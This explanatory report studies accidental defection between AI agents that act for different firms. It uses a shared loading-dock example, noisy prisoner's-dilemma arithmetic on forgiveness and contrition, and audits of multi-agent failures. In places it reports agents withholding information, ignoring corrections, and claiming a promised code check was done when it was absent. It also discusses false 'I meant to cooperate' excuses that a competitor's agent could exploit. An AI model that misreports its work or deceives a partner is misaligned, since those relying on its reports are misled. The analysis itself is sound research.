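# Preventing accidental defection between AI agents: structured messages, explicit commitments, read-backs and clarifying questions

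## What is an accidental defection between AI agents?

An accidental defection happens when an agent that meant to cooperate breaks an agreement or harms its partner. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, give a familiar human example: someone cannot answer an e-mail because the local network is down, and the sender gets angry and decides to make him wait next time. AI agents are beginning to write to one another and make small agreements for people and firms, and the same thing can happen between them. One agent misreads a message or a rule and acts on the misreading in good faith, and the other concludes that it cheated.

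### Agents and their messages

The agents discussed here run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. A model by itself only produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the word "agent" only for a model running in a loop, where it plans a step, acts through a tool such as a booking system, observes the result and plans again. The software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. When an agent "books a slot", the model writes an instruction and the harness passes it to the booking system. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

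One agent can communicate with another through a call with fixed fields, a sentence in ordinary language, or a shared file. Ordinary language is the easy choice, since models handle it well and nobody has to agree on a format beforehand. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes information or work to another. Reid and colleagues point out that a handoff between firms can fail silently, with the sender and receiver each acting on a different interpretation and no error appearing.

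Exchanges of this kind between firms were still uncommon in mid-2026. The industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose, even in-house. When one agent did pass a customer's request to another, it usually did so once and included the whole context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Misunderstandings become a problem when two agents that nobody designed to work together have to arrange something between themselves.

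### The loading dock

In an invented example, agents A and B run truck fleets for two firms that share a loading dock with room for one truck. The dock is in England and A works on English time, but B's firm is in continental Europe and its clocks are an hour ahead. The firms have agreed that whoever is using the dock finishes and then hands it over.

One morning A writes, "We'll be out by 2, then it's yours unless the Leeds truck is late." B reads this as 2 o'clock in its own time zone, which is 1 o'clock at the dock. B's truck pulls in and blocks the dock while A's is still unloading. A takes this for cheating and retaliates the next day by holding the dock through the hour it had promised to B.

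### Cooperating and defecting

The word "defect" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma, which grew out of an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in 1950, with a story supplied by Albert Tucker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess against the other. Confessing is called defection, and staying silent is called cooperation. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

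At the dock, cooperating means waiting for one's turn and defecting means pushing in. The usual payoffs, with A's given first and higher numbers better, are these:

| | B waits its turn | B pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| A waits its turn | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A pushes in | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 for waiting and 5 for pushing in. If B pushes in, A gets 0 for waiting and 1 for pushing in. A therefore does better by pushing in whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both firms reason this way, they get 1 each, but they would get 3 each if both waited.

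Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, and many others use these numbers by convention. The dilemma depends only on their order (5 > 3 > 1 > 0). Au and Nau also require that two cooperative payoffs (6 in total) exceed one 5 plus one 0. This means the firms cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other, which would earn each an average of 2.5 a day instead of the 3 from cooperating.

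On the day of the mix-up the score is 0 for A and 5 for B. That B never wanted the 5 makes no difference to the table. (A real truck stuck in a real jam might gain nothing at all; the model is crude there.)

Firms that share a dock also meet again the next day. In a repeated game, each player can respond tomorrow to what the other does today, which gives both a reason to cooperate. This also makes accidents dangerous, because players respond to the move rather than the intention behind it. They may retaliate against an accidental defection, and over many rounds the losses can grow well beyond those from the first hour the dock is blocked.

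If A and B worked for the same firm, neither would gain by pushing in, and a truck arriving at the wrong hour would waste some time but arouse no suspicion. Most experiments on language-model agents give the agents a shared goal like this. Between firms whose interests partly conflict, the same mistake wastes the same time and also looks like deliberate defection, so evidence that a remedy works among teammates doesn't show that it works among rivals.

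### Accident, intent and incompetence

Whether a defection is accidental depends on what the agent was aiming to do when it acted. Reid and colleagues use words of this kind only to describe patterns of behaviour, so an agent "plans" if it produces output that one would associate with planning in a person. "Meant to cooperate" can be used in the same way. In this sense B meant to cooperate, because it was instructed to keep the agreement and wrote a plan to arrive once the dock was free.

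If B had instead read the hour correctly, worked out that a truck at 1 o'clock would save it an hour, and sent the truck then, the same act would have been a deliberate defection. A's retaliation rests on a mistake, but it is also deliberate because A intended to punish B.

Incompetence is different from accidental defection. Suppose B knows the right hour and intends to keep it, but cannot plan a route, so its trucks arrive at all times of day. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates incompetence from deliberate withholding in language-model agents by searching their private reasoning for explicit talk of withholding and leverage. An agent can do badly at a joint task with hardly any such talk because it lacks the ability to do the work. If an agent meant well, a rough test for incompetence is to tell it the right hour and run the day again. If the truck now arrives on time, the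 problem was in the communication, and better messages can fix it. An agent that cannot plan a route will block the dock again, however carefully A writes.

Single slips also count as accidents. Au and Nau distinguish mis-implementation, where a player intends one move but makes another, from misperception, where the player makes the intended move but the partner sees it wrongly. A mis-implementation changes the payoffs of that round, while a misperception does not. The loading dock example has elements of both, because B misperceived a message and a real truck ended up in the way. The line between accident and incompetence is also blurred. An agent that enters the wrong hour once in a thousand bookings has slipped, while one that does so every third time is unfit for the job, and the cases in between require judgement.

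### What the partner can see

A sees a truck but not B's clock, instructions or written plan. Van Lange and colleagues define noise, the usual term in this literature, as a gap between the intended and actual outcomes, which the actor knows about but the partner does not. They add that people tend to explain behaviour by character and intention rather than by circumstances, especially when the outcome hurts them.

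That is psychology, and it need not hold for language models. But a partner without any such bias would often reach the same verdict, for a reason that is plain arithmetic. Call the probability that a receiver takes a message or a move for something other than what it was the misreading rate, ε, and let p be A's confidence, before the incident, that B means to cooperate. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, then after one apparent defection the probability that B meant well is

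pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

Suppose A was 90 per cent sure that B meant well, and the misreading rate is 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 such days, B means well on 900, and a misreading makes it look like a cheat on 45 of those. B means to cheat on the other 100 days, and looks like a cheat on 95 of them. So B looks like a cheat on 140 days, but is innocent on only 45 of them, about a third. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) study a slightly different error, which flips the move itself between intention and execution, but the calculation is the same for an observer. They show that accident is the more likely explanation only if p, A's prior confidence that B means well, is greater than 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate. With a misreading rate of 5 per cent, A would have to have been more than 95 per cent sure of B beforehand, and this threshold rises as misreadings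 become rarer.

Evidence beyond the act itself can help show whether a defection was accidental. Au and Nau retell a story from the First World War trenches in which British and German soldiers were standing in the open when a salvo came over. A German climbed up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. According to Au and Nau, the British believed him because the apology fitted how his unit had behaved until then.

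B is in a worse position than that German, who knew that something had gone wrong. B doesn't know, because by its own clock it arrived exactly when A had said it could. B's record shows that B kept the agreement and that A broke it the next day without provocation, while A's record shows that B broke it first, so as far as either agent can tell, it has nothing to apologise for.

A also can't inspect B to find out. Reid and colleagues list this among the risks of work across firms, where neither side can inspect the design, settings or running state of the other's agent, and each firm keeps its logs to itself. Even full access might not be enough. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had access to the agents' messages but could not establish whether defection after a cooperative message came from persuasion, a misread payoff table or an error between writing the message and choosing the move.

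### Four steps at which an exchange can fail

Preventing a misreading is easier than judging one afterwards, and it helps to know where an exchange can fail. Jens Allwood and Herbert Clark independently developed a model of human conversation in the 1990s that divides communication into four levels, and *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (2021) applies it to dialogue. The listener has to attend to the speaker, hear the words, recognise what the speaker means by them, and take up the proposal. Each level depends on the ones before it. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) applies the scheme to machines, with a channel, a signal and an intention among its levels. For two software agents, the levels can be reduced to four steps: A sends a message, the message arrives, B understands it, and B acts on it.

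All four steps could have failed at the dock. Sending did go wrong in a small way, because A left out the time zone and didn't say how late "late" was or who would tell B about it. The message could have arrived as late as 3 o'clock, or a tool along the way could have cut it off after "yours" and dropped the condition about the Leeds truck. Understanding failed when B assumed its own time zone. B could also have understood everything and still acted wrongly, for example by booking from yesterday's plan. A fault at one step is often noticed only at a later one, and here A's omission did no harm until B's truck was in the way.

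Clark and Susan Brennan argue in *Grounding in communication* (1991) that a clear sentence is not enough in conversation unless both sides also come to believe that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. They call this process grounding. How much understanding is enough depends on the stakes. "By 2" would do if the dock stood empty all afternoon, but not if another truck were an hour behind. Grounding can also mislead. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) warns that apparent acceptance may hide a misunderstanding and that people readily take silence for agreement. If B had answered "Got it", A would have learnt that the message had arrived, but not which 2 o'clock B had in mind.

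The best evidence that a listener has understood a message is that it does the right thing. In the dock example, that evidence comes too late, because B's interpretation becomes clear only when the truck arrives. Four remedies are meant to catch such misunderstandings sooner or make them less likely.

Typed messages and schemas address errors in sending. A typed message is labelled with its kind (request, promise, report) and puts its content in named fields, and a schema is the machine-checkable rule for which fields it must have and what values they may take. Explicit commitments address errors in acting. A commitment is a recorded promise by one agent to another to bring something about, usually under a stated condition, so that both can compare what happened with what they agreed. An acknowledgement confirms only that a message has arrived. In a read-back, the receiver restates what it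 understood, so the sender can correct it before anyone acts. Clarifying questions also address misunderstandings, but the receiver asks them, as when B asks A whose 2 o'clock it meant before sending the truck.

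## Where do messages between agents go wrong?

The mix-up at the dock began with one badly worded sentence. To find out how common such mix-ups are, researchers have studied traces of real agents working together. A trace is the full log of a run, including the messages, the tool calls and any reasoning the agents wrote down. Teams of agents failed often in all of these audits, but estimates of how much of the failure comes from misread messages vary, largely because the audits looked at different kinds of work.

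### Fourteen ways to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for running teams of agents. The agents worked on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Most runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent, depending on the framework.

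Six experts read 150 traces without a preset list of failures and named problems as they found them. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Three annotators then labelled traces independently, five at a time. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

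This work produced a list of fourteen failure modes in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the finished work. OpenAI's o1 model then used the list to label the full collection. In a test against human experts, o1 found 77 per cent of the failures they had marked, and the experts had also marked 83 per cent of the failures it reported.

Misalignment between agents makes up about 32 per cent of the labels:

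| Failure between agents | Share of all failure labels |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and action do not match | 13.2% |
| Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| Going ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
| Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding important information | 0.85% |

The fourteen shares add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of labels, not runs. Because one run can carry several labels, the 6.8 per cent doesn't mean that agents failed to ask in one run out of fifteen.

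The largest entry is a failure at the last of the four steps, acting. The agent reasons its way to one action but takes another, which is close to what Au and Nau call mis-implementation. A clearer message from the partner would do little to prevent this.

The figure for withheld information is under one per cent, but it is uncertain. In one trace, a supervisor agent repeatedly failed to log in to a phone service. The phone agent had not told it what format the username needed, and the supervisor never asked. An annotator could reasonably call this withholding, failure to ask, or both. Cemri and colleagues warn that information can go missing because one agent kept it back, another ignored it, or it dropped out of the conversation's history. The labelling model also misses almost a quarter of what experts see, so such a small figure could easily be off by a good deal.

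Cemri and colleagues doubt that better protocols alone would fix failures in this group, because the agents they studied failed to work out what their partners needed to know even though they ran inside the same framework and wrote to each other in ordinary language. This argument rests on observation, though, and the fixes for which they report gains changed roles and checking, not message formats. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, one agent could end a discussion before the "chief executive" agent had agreed. Giving the chief executive the last word raised task success by 9.4 per cent, and checking the program against the task's overall objective raised it by 15.6 per cent.

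*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives a separate set of labels from each system's traces instead of using the list. That seems sensible, since the seven frameworks failed in quite different ways. One mostly stopped too early, for example, while another kept repeating steps.

### Pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming test in which, as at the dock, each agent knows something that the other does not. It has 652 tasks, drawn from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each has a different feature to add. An agent can read only its own assignment and works in its own copy of the code, so it can't see what its partner is changing.

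The two features are always compatible, because the researchers wrote and tested a joint solution for every set of features. But they often touch the same lines, and in 77.3 per cent of the tasks even the reference solutions for the two features conflict. The agents can send each other free-text messages at any time, and each message appears in the partner's next prompt. Each agent may take up to 100 actions. Software then merges the two sets of edits, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as indentation, and runs the tests for both features. The pair fails if the merge or any test fails.

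Agents built on GPT-5 and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25 per cent of the tasks. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded roughly twice as often. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a small trial on 46 tasks, which were evidently easier, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. Both models date from 2025, so the 25 per cent figure applies to that generation.

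An agent working alone has nobody else's edits to merge and nobody else's plans to guess, so comparing pairs with a single agent measures everything lost by splitting the work. A better test of messages is to compare pairs that can write to each other with pairs that can't. Khatua and colleagues ran that comparison too and found no significant difference in success for any of the five models they tested, even though the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, significantly so in four of the five models.

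Messages can prevent merge conflicts without helping the agents succeed. A merge conflict happens when two agents edit the same lines, and agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit where. In one case, they divided up the lines correctly but failed because they had never discussed what values their code should use. Similarly, A and B could agree on which dock they were sharing and still mean different hours by "2".

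#### Early plans and late questions

Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts 29.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for other pairs. Runs without conflicts had 2.04 planning messages for every question, compared with 1.31 in runs with conflicts. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths.

These correlations do not establish that agents should plan early and ask fewer questions, because nobody told some pairs to plan and others to hold back. A model that opens with a plan may also edit more carefully. Task difficulty does not seem to explain the advantage of a first-turn plan, which Khatua and colleagues found to be significant in seven of eight difficulty bands. The finding about questions is weaker as advice. Khatua and colleagues read the questions as a symptom, since agents already in trouble tend to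 ask more. Some questions also got no reply, so they could hardly have helped. One agent asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?", got no answer, and both carried on with assumptions that may not have been compatible.

#### Causes in fifty failed runs

To get at causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each to one of three groups.

They put 42 per cent down to expectation, where one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In their example, agent A said which file it would edit and that it would call one of B's functions, and B said where it would insert its own code. The merge still failed because A had worked as though B's code would not be there.

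Another 32 per cent were failures of commitment, in which an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the promise and had no way to verify it.

The remaining 26 per cent were failures of communication in the narrow sense, such as the unanswered question.

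On this count, about three in four failures happened even though an agent had stated a plan or made a promise. That fits the result about the free-text channel, since more messages would not have prevented most of these failures. The percentages are rough because they represent only 21, 16 and 13 runs, and sorting the runs took a good deal of interpretation. Khatua and colleagues therefore left the causes to human readers and used GPT-5 only to classify visible symptoms across all the failed runs.

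In successful runs, the agents occasionally coordinated better. Both agents confirmed a division of work instead of one declaring it, or they reserved exact line ranges, or one offered two fully worked-out options and the other picked one. Rewording the agents' instructions helped only slightly.

### Debates that end in the wrong answer

A much larger audit, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), points away from misread messages as the cause of failures. Teams of agents debated questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects, and wrote code. In most of these debates, each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise its own answer over at most five rounds. The agents were open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS with 120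 billion. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone beyond one round.

Small OpenAI models built the list of failures from these 3,211 traces and labelled them. On a sample of 200 traces, the automatic labels matched those of human annotators well, with an F1 score of 0.84 for detailed labels and 0.91 for broad ones. F1 penalises both missed and spurious labels.

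Agents failed to correct an error in 94.9 per cent of the failed debates. They misread the question in 351 of these debates, worked from different interpretations of the task in only 98 (3 per cent), and shared information poorly in 29.

That last figure is less dramatic than it sounds because of how Pitre and colleagues define a failure to correct. They count one when an error, a disagreement or a chance of correction comes up and the group fails to reach or keep the better-supported answer. A debate that runs for several rounds and still ends wrong would almost certainly meet that definition.

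The comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly is more informative. At least one error appeared in 91.2 per cent of those too. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35 per cent, but failures to correct errors appeared in 37 per cent of the successful debates and 94 per cent of the failed ones. Some of that gap may come from the labelling, because the model that annotated the successful debates did not know how they had ended, while the failed debates were labelled on the assumption that they had failed. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it. The 91.2 per cent figure is also a reason for caution about the other audits, since an error found in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure.

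Misread messages are rare in the debates but prominent among the coding pairs, most likely because the tasks differ. Debaters mostly work on the same question, and little of the important information is known to only one agent. They also get further rounds in which to notice that they have understood something differently, and Pitre and colleagues found that mismatched interpretations were among the easier errors to repair. In the example of B's truck, there were no further rounds. A handoff between two firms is more like the coding test than a debate, so the 3 per cent is a poor guide to how often such a handoff will go wrong. Still, even the successful debate groups made plenty of mistakes, which is a reason to care about checks before anyone acts.

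### The same request in other words

These audits studied messages as the agents wrote them. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) instead rewrote requests to email assistants in several styles while keeping the task the same. They used a model to discard any version that no longer asked for the same thing. Two of the researchers also checked 120 rewrites by hand and agreed in every case on whether the rewrite kept the original intent.

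An indirect request hints at what the user wants, as in "I'm not sure when the Leeds truck gets in" instead of "When does the Leeds truck get in?" The table shows GPT-5.6-terra's success rate on three tests with the original wording, and the change in percentage points for two of the styles.

| Wording | ToolTalk (conversations that require tools) | WorkBench (office email tasks) | EnronQA (questions about an email archive) |
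|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| Indirect | −22.4 | −10.7 | −3.2 |
| Formal | −13.9 | −12.2 | −1.0 (not significant) |

In the two tests with tools, performance fell mostly because agents failed to act. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that the agent made fell by 11.3 points with indirect requests and by 10.3 with formal ones, while the rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent called no tool at all from 0.4 to 12.2 per cent. Formal requests often put the requested action in a subordinate clause ("I am writing to ask whether it might be possible to move the meeting"), which may partly explain this.

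The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. Making requests more concise, which was meant as a neutral control, also lowered performance on ToolTalk by 9 points, so part of the drop there may come from any rewording. Only 64 of the 90 WorkBench tasks had an indirect version that passed the checks. But the harm from indirect wording looks general. It appeared in all three models that Chen and colleagues tested on ToolTalk and EnronQA, and was significant in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark.

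The requests imitated those of a human user, so they don't show whether agents write to each other so indirectly. If agents do, one could defect by accident because it missed a request. Suppose B has agreed to tell A about delays when asked, and A writes, "It would help to know if your truck is running late." B takes this as a remark and sends nothing. B wouldn't think it had done anything wrong, but to A it would appear to be ignoring the agreement.

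### Shared goals and unknown intentions

Nearly all the agents in these studies worked toward a shared goal. The debaters all sought one right answer, and each team that Cemri and colleagues examined worked on a single task. The coding pairs came a little closer to having separate principals, because each agent had its own feature to deliver. But a failed merge counted as a failure for both, so neither gained by overriding the other.

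Some of the findings should still apply to rivals. A model that overlooks an indirect request will probably overlook it no matter who benefits. The figures on withheld information and ignored corrections may not apply, because two firms competing for the same dock have reasons to withhold information and resist correction.

The labels also don't indicate intent. Khatua and colleagues use "broken commitment" for a confident claim that a change is complete when the change is absent from the merged code. The agent that promised a check at lines 100 to 104 fits the definition. It may never have written the check, may have written it and later overwritten it, or may have reported the work done while its own notes showed otherwise. Deliberate cheating is the least likely of these in a test where both agents succeed or fail together, but the label alone would not show that. If the agents represented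 firms with partly opposed interests, the same promise and missing lines could have any of the three explanations.

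## What does one misreading cost when agents retaliate?

When a promised change is missing, or a truck is in the way, the injured agent has to decide whether to retaliate or let it pass. How much harm a misreading does depends mostly on that decision. The repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise is a simple model that shows why.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose A and B share the dock every day, with the same payoffs as before: each gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both push in, and if only one pushes in, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both play tit-for-tat, waiting on the first day and then copying what the other seemed to do the day before. Each firm misreads the other's move with probability ε, and one misreading does not make another more likely. On day 1 both wait, but A believes B pushed in.

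| Day | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waits | waits | 3, 3 |
| 2 | pushes in | waits | 5, 0 |
| 3 | waits | pushes in | 0, 5 |
| 4 | pushes in | waits | 5, 0 |

Each firm now retaliates for the other's defection the day before, so the two will keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a day instead of 3, so together they lose 1 point a day.

Only another misreading can end the feud, and it is just as likely to make things worse. On day 2, for example, A pushed in and B waited. If B mistakes A's push for a wait, both wait on day 3 and the feud is over. But if A mistakes B's wait for a push, both push in on day 3 and keep doing so until one of them misreads again.

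In the long run, both firms wait on a quarter of the days, are in the alternating feud on half, and both push in on the remaining quarter. Each firm therefore cooperates half the time and earns ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 a day on average.

Two tit-for-tat players end up cooperating half the time whatever the value of ε, as long as misreadings happen at all. Since either firm can misread, the first mistake comes after about 10 days on average if ε is 5 per cent, and after about 50 days if it is 1 per cent. But misreadings also end feuds, so when they are rarer, each feud lasts longer.

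A lower misreading rate still helps in a short relationship. Cooperation starts at 100 per cent, and its distance from 50 per cent is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each day. Over the first ten days, the firms cooperate an average of 83 per cent of the time at a 5 per cent misreading rate, and 96 per cent at a 1 per cent rate.

### What forgiveness buys

Now suppose that a firm which thinks the other pushed in waits anyway with probability g. Let c be the share of days on which each firm waits in the long run. A firm sees its partner wait in two cases: the partner waited and the firm read it correctly, or the partner pushed in and the firm misread it. The share of days on which it sees a wait is therefore

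s = (1 − ε)c + ε(1 − c).

The firm waits on all of those days and on a fraction g of the rest, so c = s + g(1 − s). Putting in s and solving for c gives

c = (g + (1 − g)ε) / (1 − (1 − g)(1 − 2ε)).

With g = 0 this is ε/2ε, or one half, as in plain tit-for-tat. With g = 1/3 and a 5 per cent misreading rate, the firms cooperate about 92 per cent of the time and their average payoff is about 2.91. At a 1 per cent rate, they cooperate about 98 per cent of the time and their average payoff is about 2.98.

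If agents forgive with probability g, a misreading leads to a retaliation with probability 1 − g, and each retaliation leads to another with the same probability. If no second misreading interferes, the expected number of retaliations is (1 − g)/g, which is two for g = 1/3 and nine for g = 1/10. Each retaliation lowers the pair's total score by 1 point. Under plain tit-for-tat, only another mistake can stop the chain.

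### What it costs against a cheat

A forgiving firm waits on a share ε + g(1 − ε) of days when its partner always pushes in. The partner earns 5 on those days and 1 on the others. The table compares the partner's gain with how much two forgiving firms cooperate with each other.

| Chance of forgiving (g) | Cooperation, ε = 5% | Cooperation, ε = 1% | Cheat's daily payoff, ε = 5% | Cheat's daily payoff, ε = 1% |
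|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 1/10 | 76% | 92% | 1.58 | 1.44 |
| 1/3 | 92% | 98% | 2.47 | 2.36 |

At a 5 per cent misreading rate, two firms can reach 92 per cent cooperation by forgiving a third of apparent offences. At a 1 per cent rate, they can reach the same level by forgiving only a tenth. This is much safer, because a firm that always cheats then earns 1.44 a day instead of 2.47. Clearer messages do little in the long run for agents that never forgive, but they let forgiving agents cooperate just as often while forgiving fewer apparent offences.

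Occasional cheating is harder to deter than constant cheating. Pushing in once against a waiting partner gains 2 points today but loses 3 tomorrow if the partner retaliates. When g = 1/3 and nobody misreads anything, the partner retaliates with probability 2/3, so the expected loss is also 2. A third is therefore the most that a firm can forgive without making single offences profitable. Misreadings lower that limit, since the partner sometimes overlooks a real offence and sometimes retaliates for nothing. With g still at 1/3, a 5 per cent misreading rate reduces the expected loss to 1.8, so occasional cheating becomes slightly profitable. With g = 1/10 and a 1 per cent rate, the expected loss is about 2.6, which is more than the gain.

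All this assumes that mistakes are independent, but the one at the dock would recur. B read "2" as an hour in its own time zone, and would do the same whenever A left the time zone out. Forgiveness would then mean tolerating a blocked dock each time. Only a better message or a question can stop this kind of mistake from recurring.

### Contrition

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare generosity, the forgiveness just described, with two other strategies. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn. A player using the Pavlov rule changes its move after a low payoff. After one accidental defection, two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperating.

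Wu and Axelrod used tournaments, simulations and theory, and found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, while contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster against players that had. Contrition is attractive between rivals because the player at fault takes the loss and a cheat gains nothing.

Contrition requires the player at fault to know about the fault, though. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, and an agent that books the wrong hour by mistake can find the error in its own log. B misread A's message, so it would find no error in its log, and someone would have to tell it what the message meant before contrition could work.

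### How people handle noise

People are fairly patient when they know that mistakes happen. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so a game lasted about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer changed one intended move in eight to its opposite, so the errors were in the moves themselves rather than in how players read them. Players learnt when their own move had been changed, but not when their partner's had.

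Cooperating meant paying a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. When the benefit was four times the cost, the researchers also ran the game with fewer errors and with none:

| Share of moves changed | Overall cooperation | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Went back to cooperating after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
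| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

With one error in sixteen moves, people became patient enough to cooperate as much as they did without errors, but at one in eight their patience no longer made up for the errors. If agents behaved similarly, halving a high error rate could restore most of the lost cooperation, and removing the remaining errors would add little.

In simulations against the mix of strategies that people seemed to use, how much this patience earned depended on the ratio of benefit to cost. When the benefit was four times the cost, the best strategy in use was to defect only after two defections in a row, and always defecting earned 29 per cent less. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, always defecting earned the most, and the patient strategy earned less than half as much. Patience could also be exploited. In the more rewarding game, a player who defected in the first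 round and was patient from then on would have earned slightly more than the patient players, though Fudenberg and colleagues found hardly anyone doing this.

#### Does it help to say "I meant to cooperate"?

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, added messages to the same kind of game. They had 312 people in Nottingham play with one move in eight reversed. In half the sessions, each player also sent one of two messages, "I chose A" or "I chose B", where A meant cooperating. The partner saw the message together with the actual move. Messages always arrived correctly, cost nothing and could be false.

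The effect of messages depended on the gain from cooperating. When the benefit was twice the cost, messages raised overall cooperation from 33 to 44 per cent. When it was 1.5 times the cost, overall cooperation went from 25 to 21 per cent with messages, a difference that could be due to chance. First-round cooperation fell from 39 to 28 per cent, which was borderline significant.

Most messages matched the sender's intended move: 78 per cent in the game with the higher benefit and 68 per cent in the other. But almost all the false ones came from people who chose to defect and claimed they had chosen to cooperate, which is the claim an accidental defector needs others to believe. Of the defections accompanied by this claim, only 24 per cent were real accidents in the higher-benefit game and 8 per cent in the other.

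Partners trusted the excuse about as much as it deserved. In the game with the higher benefit, a player whose previous move and message had both been cooperative went unpunished for a defection 52 per cent of the time if it sent the excuse and 29 per cent if it admitted defecting. A player that used the excuse twice in a row went unpunished only 16 per cent of the time.

When cooperation was worth little, people who usually opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned 0.43 units a round, against 0.24 for the rest. When cooperation was worth more, people who usually opened with honest cooperation earned more than the others (0.95 against 0.85), but the few who always defected and always claimed to have cooperated did about as well as the cooperators. Arechar and colleagues suggest that most people avoided this strategy because they dislike lying or never learnt that it pays.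 We can't count on either reason to stop a competitor's agent from using it.

### How language-model agents retaliate

Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was unforgiving after a single defection. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites that result and reports milder behavior from GPT-5.2. In the experiment, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most against GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. GPT-5.2 usually opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. Tit-for-tat described its play best, and the model punished defections for longer than people did.

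These games had no noise, so the model had few chances to punish anyone by mistake. Two agents that played this way and sometimes misread each other would come close to the feud worked out above, even if both started by cooperating.

One chat before the game raised people's cooperation with the model from 49 to 84 per cent, and further chats before every round added less than one point. Anwar and Georgalos think the later chats had nothing left to repair. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in which people played other people and saw each other's moves correctly only nine times in ten. There, talking before every round brought further gains, and at least 94 per cent of the players adopted lenient, forgiving strategies. The experiments also differed in whether people played a model or each other, so the contrast proves little, but we would expect it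 if continued talk is mainly useful for clearing up mistakes.

#### Free-form talk

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had two copies of the same model play four games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as at the dock. They tested four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair played ten rounds, and in half of the runs both agents sent a one-sentence message before each move. The researchers measured how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next. Across all games, messages cut this rate from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent, and in the prisoner's dilemma it fell by 45.8 percentage points.

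The effect varied widely between models. Switching fell by 83 points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, talk made play significantly less stable.

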